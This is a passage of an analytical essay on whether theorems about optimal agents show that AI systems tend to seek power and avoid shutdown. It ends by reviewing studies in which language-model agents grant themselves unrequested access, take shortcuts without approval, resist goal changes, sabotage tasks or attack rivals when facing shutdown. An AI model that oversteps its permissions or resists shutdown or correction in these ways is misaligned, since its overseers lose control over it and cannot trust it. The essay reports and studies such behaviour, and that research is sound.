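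In general, a rule is retargetable n times over from outcomes A to outcomes B if n swaps each turn any setting that favours A into one that favours B, and no two swaps ever produce the same setting. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the settings that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one in every orbit. In the hallway graph, a patient agent's shutdown reward can be swapped with the reward of any of three rooms, so n is 3 and at least 3/4 of the settings in which the agent is not indifferent favour carrying on.

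The theorem covers some strange decision rules. One takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random, so it survives with probability 2/3. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses death, because that rule is not retargetable.

This generality limits what the result shows about the convergent pursuit thesis. The random player "tends to seek power" only in the sense that two of the three outcomes involve staying alive. It isn't pursuing survival, and it would behave the same way with different desires. We can use the two-to-one majority to learn which desires rationalise staying alive for an optimal player, but for other decision rules we learn only how often they land in the larger set. We need to know more about a rule before we can call that pursuit.

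### Goals that training leaves open

An agent trained on one reward function may learn a different goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit what the agent did in training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

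Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit the training rewards. They then put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else, and suppose that it can't get back from there to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the states it can now reach didn't affect the training rewards, so swapping them should yield another goal that fits. If the agent can reach n states that it can revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the non-indifferent goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown.

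"Often enough" means that the discounted number of visits exceeds 1. This requirement arises because, in this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward once and then everything stops. In the hallway graph, the discounted number of visits to a room is γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 if γ is above 1/2. The bound for three rooms is then 3/4 again.

The model also assumes that no reward is negative, and this assumption affects the agent's choice. Suppose the agent in the hallway graph is extremely patient. If all rewards are positive, it always carries on, because a small reward collected enough times exceeds a single large one. If all rewards are negative, it always shuts down, because only shutdown stops them. If each reward is independently as likely to be positive as negative, it carries on unless all three rooms have negative rewards, so the probability that it carries on is 7/8. In Turner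 and colleagues' version, where the agent receives the shutdown state's reward forever, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the agent's choice. But a penalty that applies only to the steps in which the agent keeps running makes shutdown more attractive in both models.

Swapping rewards among unvisited states keeps a goal compatible with training only if the agent couldn't have reached those states from the training states. If it could have, a far-sighted agent whose goal put a huge reward on one of them would have gone there during training, so that goal doesn't fit what the agent did. The argument is safest when the designer moves the agent to a separate environment, such as a new CoinRun level.

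Even there, the assumption of a random draw is doubtful. The CoinRun agent went for the end of the level, a simple feature that the new levels shared with the old ones, so its rewards for new states weren't arbitrary. As with the counter's positions, an agent probably values unfamiliar states much as it values similar familiar ones, and permuting the rewards doesn't account for this.

### Resources that bring in more resources

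The agent in the hallway gains options by staying alive, but it never gathers anything. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled gathering in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015). As Thorstad sets out their model, the universe has a finite number of regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an act in each. It keeps what it doesn't spend, and what it spends may bring in new resources, depending on the act and the region's state:

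resources at the next step = unspent resources + resources from each region.

The agent sums its utility, without discounting, over all regions and all steps up to a fixed last step. Having more resources at one step lets the agent choose from more acts at the next, and some of those acts bring in more resources.

A small example shows how quickly this can build up. The agent starts with one unit. At home, it can use up a unit to make something worth 1. In a distant region, a unit invested at one step comes back as two at the next. The agent does best by investing everything until the last step and then using it all at home. This yields 4 with three steps and 512 with ten, whereas an agent that never invests in the distant region gets 1 in either case.

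Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a way of acting in a region that always returns at least the resources invested and sometimes returns more. Their three theorems concern an agent that could take one without disrupting an optimal plan for the other regions:

- If the agent doesn't care what happens in the region, taking the cheap lunch is also optimal.
- If the extra resources would also bring it more utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
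- If the agent does care about the region, but can lose at most c there, every optimal strategy still extracts resources when the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

The bound c has to cover all the steps together, because the agent adds up its utility over time. In the example, the agent leaves the distant region alone over three steps only if doing so is worth at least 3 to it, and over ten steps only if doing so is worth at least 511. The longer the future, the more an agent must value an untouched region to leave it alone.

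The agent also leaves a region alone if extracting its resources uses up more than it yields, if too little time remains to use them, or if the agent wants nothing more that they could provide. The last condition applies to Gallow's milk-fetching agent, which needs only one quart of milk.

Under Gallow's random sampling, an agent has probability zero of being exactly indifferent to a region, so the first two theorems apply to almost none of his agents. But we can draw the desires at random in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's illustration, the Bit Universe. Each region holds bits that are 1 (unspent), 0 (spent) or X (disordered). The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It gives each region a weight and wants to maximize the weighted number of 1s.

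Suppose the weights of n regions are independent and identically distributed, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the agent's favourite region has enough 0s and there is enough time, the agent spares the 1s in a given region only if that region's weight is positive and the highest. The probability of this is (1/n)(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which is 0.375 for two regions and about 0.1 for ten. So with ten regions, the agent burns the 1s in any given region about nine times in ten. Otherwise it fills the region with 1s, so the region still changes.

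This bias is much stronger than the single-choice resource examples could produce, but it depends on desires of a special form. Every agent in the Bit Universe wants either as many 1s as possible or as few as possible, so it always has a use for more energy. None wants a particular pattern of bits, or wants the bits left alone.

Thorstad objects that the designers set the weights and could give a large one to the region where humans live. Resources would then flow into that region from the others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that a large weight makes the agent fill the human region with 1s, which may not be anything humans want. This is a good answer, at least as a warning, but it relies on the claim that human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match the agent's. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't support that claim.

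### What the rewards attach to

In Turner and colleagues' model, rewards attach to states, so an agent can't care how it reached a state. Gallow's term for this is a small-world decision, since many courses of action lead to the same state and must receive the same reward there. The model can't represent an agent that wants never to have resisted an order to shut down unless the states record whether it did.

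A small change to the hallway graph shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent has three further steps after the hallway, and at each one it presses one of three buttons to choose which room to be in. If it has shut down, the buttons do nothing. The table gives the probability of carrying on if the values of all the distinct items are independent and have the same distribution.

| What has value | Items after shutting down | Items after carrying on | Carries on |
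|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| The sequence of rooms observed | 1 | 27 | 0.96 |
| The sequence of observations and button presses | 27 | 27 | 0.50 |

The number of observed sequences triples with each step, so the bias towards carrying on soon approaches certainty. If each sequence of button presses also counts as different, the bias disappears, because the agent can press the dead buttons in 27 ways too. The same happens in Gillen's deterministic model, where each first act begins an equal number of histories.

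The last row depends on the convention that an agent in a terminal state of a Markov decision process still "acts" at every step, although its acts change nothing. A machine that is off does not act, so it would be more natural to count one history after shutdown, and the probability of carrying on would then be 0.96 again. Gallow's grand worlds are closer to this second way of counting, because they record the agent's choices and an agent that has shut down makes none. Moving from states to histories therefore need not remove the bias, but it makes the size of the bias depend on how finely we divide the histories. The ribbon-wrapped prizes raised the same problem. An agent that likes the first room probably likes many of the 27 sequences that include it.

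Histories are also a problem for the average-reward theorems and Krakovna and Kramar's result, which both need a finite set of states, some of which the agent can revisit. A complete history gets longer with every step. If the state includes the whole history, the agent never returns to a state, so there are no lasting states or cycles to count, and an endless process has infinitely many states. The theorems apply to agents that would be content with the same thing over and over, such as being in a favourite room, but not to an agent whose goal is to do something once.

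### What follows from counting permutations

In his two papers, Thorstad accepts that the theorems are valid but questions what they show about AI. His most basic argument is one he calls "motivational inertness." He imagines an agent in Turner and colleagues' graph that gives the shutdown state a reward of 3 and every other state a reward between 0 and 2. There are 1,680 distinct ways to assign its eight rewards to the states. For a fully patient agent, 1,210 of them make some other course better than shutdown, 321 make shutdown uniquely best, and the rest are ties. But the agent acts on the values it has, so it shuts down. Similarly, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping these two values would make him a robber, but that fact doesn't influence what he does.

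The reply is that the permutations describe what an observer doesn't know, as in Take or Wait, rather than how the agent deliberates. On this reading, the count is a reasonable guide for someone who has no idea which state received which number, but a poor guide to Thorstad's conduct, because we know a good deal about people like him. Thorstad considers a related reading, on which a slightly different training process could easily have produced the permuted values. He answers that an agent able to learn about morality is unlikely to end up with them if its training is reasonably good.

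Turner and colleagues partly concede this. Designers try to choose a good reward function, they note, so the members of an orbit may not be equally likely, though they add that avoiding bad reward functions may be hard. Thorstad objects that this claim of difficulty needs an argument. Krakovna and Kramar begin to supply one, since training in their model fixes the agent's values only for the states it has visited. Their result also suggests a remedy. If the designers include shutdown and its alternatives in training, those states are no longer new, and the theorem's conditions fail.

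Among the critics, Thorstad wants stronger assumptions about designers and training, because little follows without them. But Tarsney points out that a result depending on substantial assumptions about the agent's goals or environment can give the convergence thesis only limited support. Both points seem right. The fewer assumptions a theorem makes, the less informative it is about any actual system, but a theorem tailored to a particular way of training would no longer be about agents in general.

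Thorstad's Dreamland example tests whether we should be counting states. He argues that if agents would see Dreamland's states as all alike, the argument about shutdown fails too, but this doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose there are 97 states in Dreamland and three rooms outside it. If the states' values are independent and the agent is fully patient, it enters Dreamland with probability 0.97. If the Dreamland states instead share nearly the same value, that probability falls to about 1/4, but the agent avoids a single shutdown state just as often as before. So a defender can stop counting near-duplicates and keep the bias against shutdown, provided that the three rooms differ in ways the agent cares about. But Turner and colleagues' theorems treat all states alike, so the defender needs other grounds for judging which differences matter to the agent.

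Thorstad suggests another simple fix for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent: multiply the utility of each act by the probability that humans would judge it not to be catastrophic. This needs more care with negative utilities than he gives it. If an act has a utility of −10 and only a 10 per cent chance of being acceptable, its weighted utility is −1, so the weighting makes the act look better. His alternative is to ignore every act whose probability of being acceptable is below some threshold. This avoids the problem but still relies on the agent's estimate of what humans would think.

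Thorstad also complains that the theorems portray agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to moral reasons. He points out that cognitive scientists regard reinforcement learning as a badly incomplete account of human thinking, and that a system trained by simple rewards may develop much richer reasoning. This does not undermine Turner and colleagues' mathematics, because a Markov decision process describes the agent's problem and not its psychology. An agent could find the optimal policy by any kind of thinking. The moral part of the complaint is stronger. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) responds to a similar point by arguing that an AI may know perfectly well what people want and still not do it, since this knowledge guides its acts only if its objective gives weight to what people want. That is correct, but it shows only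 that moral understanding is not enough to make an AI act morally. It does not show that moral motivation will be missing, and Thorstad asks for an argument that it will be.

He also observes that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model does take resources from regions where others may live, but only if it cares less about those regions than about what it can get elsewhere with the resources. The model leaves open how likely that is.

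## From a bias in the first choice to a prediction about behaviour

The probabilities so far, such as 0.9 for waiting in Take or Wait and 3/4 for avoiding shutdown in the hallway graph, each describe one act in one small decision. Someone who argues that advanced AI will be dangerous has to go further and predict that an agent will seriously harm people to get what it wants. That prediction requires further assumptions about what the agent would lose by doing so and what else it cares about.

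### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

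The first two correspond to the convergent value thesis and the convergent pursuit thesis. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the third. His main example is an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which some misaligned AI systems seek power over people, the problem grows until humanity has lost all its power, and that loss is an existential catastrophe.

The example of money shows how much the claims differ. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer would rob a bank to get it. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

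A simple inequality shows what each claim needs. Suppose a bid for power succeeds with probability p. Success gives the agent a gain g from what it can do with the power, less the disvalue h that it places on disempowering people. Failure costs it f. The bid is better than doing nothing if

p · (g − h) > (1 − p) · f.

Goal Realization is only the claim that g is positive for most agents. For Goal Pursuit to hold, p must also be high enough and f low enough, and the bid must be better than both doing nothing and the agent's other options. If the bid has a one in ten chance of success, for example, g − h must be more than nine times f. For Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, these conditions must still hold when the bid is for power over everyone, so h matters most in that case.

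Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that could make the bid worthwhile. In "catastrophic underweighting", h is too low because the agent gives human disempowerment much less disvalue than it should. In "rapid swamping", the agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs even a large h. Lesser misalignment, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea, would not make the bid worthwhile.

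### From a bias to a likely act

Gallow gives the example of being asked to pick a number between one and a billion. He is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but he is very unlikely to pick either. In the same way, an agent could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but very unlikely to do either.

This point applies only partly to the multi-step results. In Take or Wait, the agent will probably wait on the first day because so many plans begin that way, but those plans have different endings. With ten prizes, each of the nine later ones has only a 0.1 chance of being the agent's favourite. If just one of those nine involves harming people, an observer who is 90 per cent sure that the agent will wait should be only 10 per cent sure that it will go on to do the harm.

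The agent also becomes less likely to choose the first act as the value it loses by doing so rises. The next table gives the probability that the agent waits on the first day if the prizes have independent, normally distributed values and waiting subtracts a single fixed amount.

| Cost of waiting, in standard deviations | 10 prizes | 100 prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
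| 2 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

If waiting lowers the agent's utility by three standard deviations and there are ten prizes, the agent is as likely to wait as it was to take the first prize when waiting had no penalty. So we can infer little from a strong bias towards a first step with a small penalty about what the agent would do if the penalty were large. Tarsney says that the most interesting probabilities to calculate would be those of an agent seeking power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

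### Whether an agent would do better without people

Gallow thinks it is unclear whether any of the three biases he found makes human extinction more likely.

His first bias favours acts that leave less to chance. A world without people might be more predictable, though he is not sure. Even if it were, a plan to eliminate people could leave a lot to chance, because its result might depend heavily on how people responded.

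The bias towards later choices could also favour either removing people or keeping them around. People might end the agent's existence, so it might have more choices if they were gone. But other agents who deliberate tend to force decisions on us, and a future without them might involve very few choices.

An agent might resist people who want to shut it down and change its desires. People could also help it get what it wants, depending on what that is.

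The second of these arguments would be better if it counted outcomes instead of choices, because the number of reachable outcomes produced the bias in Take or Wait. Having to answer more questions from other people does not by itself let an agent bring about more outcomes. But extinction is permanent, whereas an agent that leaves people alone can still get rid of them later, unless they stop it first. Leaving them alone therefore keeps open both futures with people and futures without them.

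Suppose there are two final outcomes with people, two without, and one in which people have shut the agent down. If the agent gets rid of people now, it can choose between the two outcomes without them. If it waits, it can choose among those two and the two with people, unless people shut it down first. Assume that each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, with no ties. If the risk of shutdown is tiny, the agent gets rid of people at once only if its favourite is one of the two outcomes without them, which has a probability of 0.4. As shutdown becomes certain, the probability that it gets rid of people at once rises to 2/3, because it is then comparing the better of the two outcomes without people with being shut down.

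Keeping options open therefore favours restraint unless people threaten the agent, in which case it favours getting rid of them. But both figures also depend on the model containing equal numbers of outcomes with and without people. With eight outcomes that include people and two that don't, the first figure would fall from 0.4 to 2/11, or about 0.18.

### A verdict of "mostly false"

Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", because for most of the means on Bostrom's list there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not. "Mostly false" seems too strong. Bostrom's claim was about a wide range of situations, so it allows for exceptions, and Gallow declines to say how common the various decisions are. Without that information, his examples show that the thesis is unproven in general,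 and false if we read it as covering every decision. His claim that the biases do not on their own support Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is better supported.

Tarsney replies, in effect, that a danger doesn't have to be the default outcome to matter. He says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would show power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. This is compatible with everything Gallow proves. It is also hard to dispute as a point about risk, since people take precautions against much less likely disasters.

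But even odds are more worrying if they hold between seeking power and all the alternatives together than if they hold between seeking power and each alternative separately. By Gallow's Proposition 3, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer seeking power to gardening as the reverse. The same is true of gardening and any third pursuit, so this is no special reason to fear power-seeking. With thousands of alternatives, each pursuit, including seeking power, might have only a small chance of being best. Supporting the more worrying claim requires showing that plans for many different ends begin by seeking power, which the multi-step models try to do.

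Tarsney also argues that a successful bid for power could be catastrophic in several ways. Losing control of the future might be catastrophic in itself, the agent might have seized power by wiping people out, or it might use its power for a final goal that leaves no room for people. In the last case, most of the harm comes from the final goal, so predicting that harm requires some idea of what the agent wants.

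### Random desires or trained desires

All these probabilities depend on how we distribute probability over the agent's possible desires. Gallow thinks the orthogonality thesis supports sampling the desires at random when nobody has designed them. He argues that considering only the few desires that come to mind would project human motives onto an alien mind. He calls the effects of training a fair concern, but sets it aside.

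The orthogonality thesis is only about which desires are possible, so the best case for random sampling starts from ignorance. If we know nothing about what an agent wants, we have no reason to favour one outcome over another, and Tarsney's symmetry condition expresses this. The approach is also useful to people who know a little more. Tarsney argues that if agents with most final goals tend to seek power, developers who find it hard to control what an agent wants should not be extremely confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out.

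Training has produced goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and which put a bucket over its head, blocking its view of them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

On the other side, developers create an agent by training it, not by drawing its desires from the space of all desires, so only the desires that training might produce matter for predicting what it will do. Thorstad extends his example of the old lady whom he would rather help than rob. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, there are many more ways to reassign his values so that he prefers a crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of an AI system that can learn about morality and is trained reasonably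 well.

He adds that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human life is less likely to learn a foolish substitute goal than a simple agent in a game with keys and chests. Part of his evidence is a conversation in which he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the problem with the instruction, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task when nobody had asked it a moral question.

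Thorstad's side is right about what a prediction requires, and Tarsney largely accepts this. He says that predicting an agent's choice can require substantive information about the process that generates its desires, and that he has not argued that the goals of real agents will be anything like random. The examples of failed training do not support random sampling either. They suggest a distribution concentrated on the intended goal and on simple substitutes for it. The agent with the keys, for instance, acquired a desire for something that had gone along with reward.

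In the multi-step case, suppose we are 95 per cent confident that training has made an agent want the first of ten prizes most, and otherwise treat its desires as random. The probability that it waits is then 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and adding more prizes can never raise this above 0.05. The result now depends mainly on our confidence in the training and hardly at all on the number of prizes, which determined it under random sampling.

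Other results are less sensitive to the distribution. In Tarsney's budget example, the large budget was better for every agent that preferred some outcomes to others, so it is better for trained agents too, as long as they don't mind how they get the budget. Training may also strengthen some biases. An agent that wants as many keys as possible is like the agent that wanted to push the counter as far as it could, which always chose the upgrade.

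Giving an agent the intended goal also doesn't remove its reasons to gain resources first. An agent trained to want the rare stamp still sets out to earn money. To prevent that, developers would also have to make it averse to certain means. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's desires, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. But if we know that developers have trained an agent to stay within its permissions, we have some evidence about its desires, and the question is how well the training worked.

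### Tests on language-model agents

Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to desire, if they have desires at all. Several recent studies test something close to this by giving a language model a job and checking whether it acquires resources or access, or prolongs its own existence, when the job doesn't require it.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven leading models administer a Linux computer in a sealed test environment. In each run, the model was given ten tasks in a single conversation and could see all their names from the start, so it had later choices to prepare for. Every task had a harmless solution that was good enough, but extra access might have seemed useful. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account might also give itself administrator rights that nobody had mentioned. In some conditions, the instructions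 included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests.

Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking was between zero and about 5 per cent for each model. Other language models acted as judges, and because they tended to flag too much, Azarm and colleagues corrected the rates using human judgements. As a check, they also explicitly told models to seek power. The judges detected it every time, though subtle, unprompted cases may be harder to detect.

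Azarm and colleagues found that resistance to having goals changed was more pronounced than power-seeking, but classified it as a separate failing. The low figures for power-seeking therefore leave out goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's analysis supports best.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied the reasons for taking a shortcut. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task had eight versions, which differed, among other things, in whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it was useful, and whether the official procedure could succeed. They ran each model three times on each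 version, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the computer, so the main result did not depend on interpreting the model's stated reasoning.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of these cases. They took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9 per cent of the cases. The average of 5 per cent therefore describes few of the models or tasks well.

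Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline version. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. Each version had 210 runs, so agents took the shortcut in 33 more runs when the procedure was blocked. They took it only 86 times across all versions, so they could have done so in at most 59 of the blocked runs, or 28 per cent. In the other blocked runs, they may have respected the rule or never found a way round it.

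This is some evidence that the models take a forbidden step more often when they need it to reach a goal. It is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different goals will take the same step. Each task had its own goal and shortcut, and some of the shortcuts don't appear on any list of convergent means. A more direct test would give agents with many different goals the same early opportunity, such as extra computing power.

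Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour need not come from strategic planning against human interests. A model might have learned to finish tasks almost regardless of the consequences, or misread what the rules allowed. They note that earlier studies reported high rates of sabotage when models faced shutdown during simple maths tasks, and that a follow-up analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

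The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the agent's situation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), pairs of simulated agents ran short of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials under the default prompt, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. The other four models never attacked under either prompt. The reported averages and spreads fit six trials per condition, which would mean that GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the default prompt and one of six under the game prompt. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, GPT-4o may have been playing the role each prompt suggested, and its attacks would then be weak evidence of a lasting desire to survive.

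Even an agent that rarely oversteps will probably do so at some point over a long period of use. If it oversteps in 2 per cent of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in 100 tasks is about 87 per cent. Most such cases would be minor, which is another reason to keep the probability of an act separate from the harm it would do.

The low rates in the two larger studies have at least two possible explanations. Extra power may have been of little use in such short jobs, as it was to Gallow's milk-fetching agent. Or training may have made the models averse to taking power without permission, even when it would have helped. If the first is correct, we should expect higher rates in longer jobs, where the agent has more later choices to prepare for. If the second is correct, the rates should stay low for as long as the aversion outweighs the benefit.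 We can't tell from either study which is correct, because Azarm and colleagues used ten tasks in every run and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept their workflows short.
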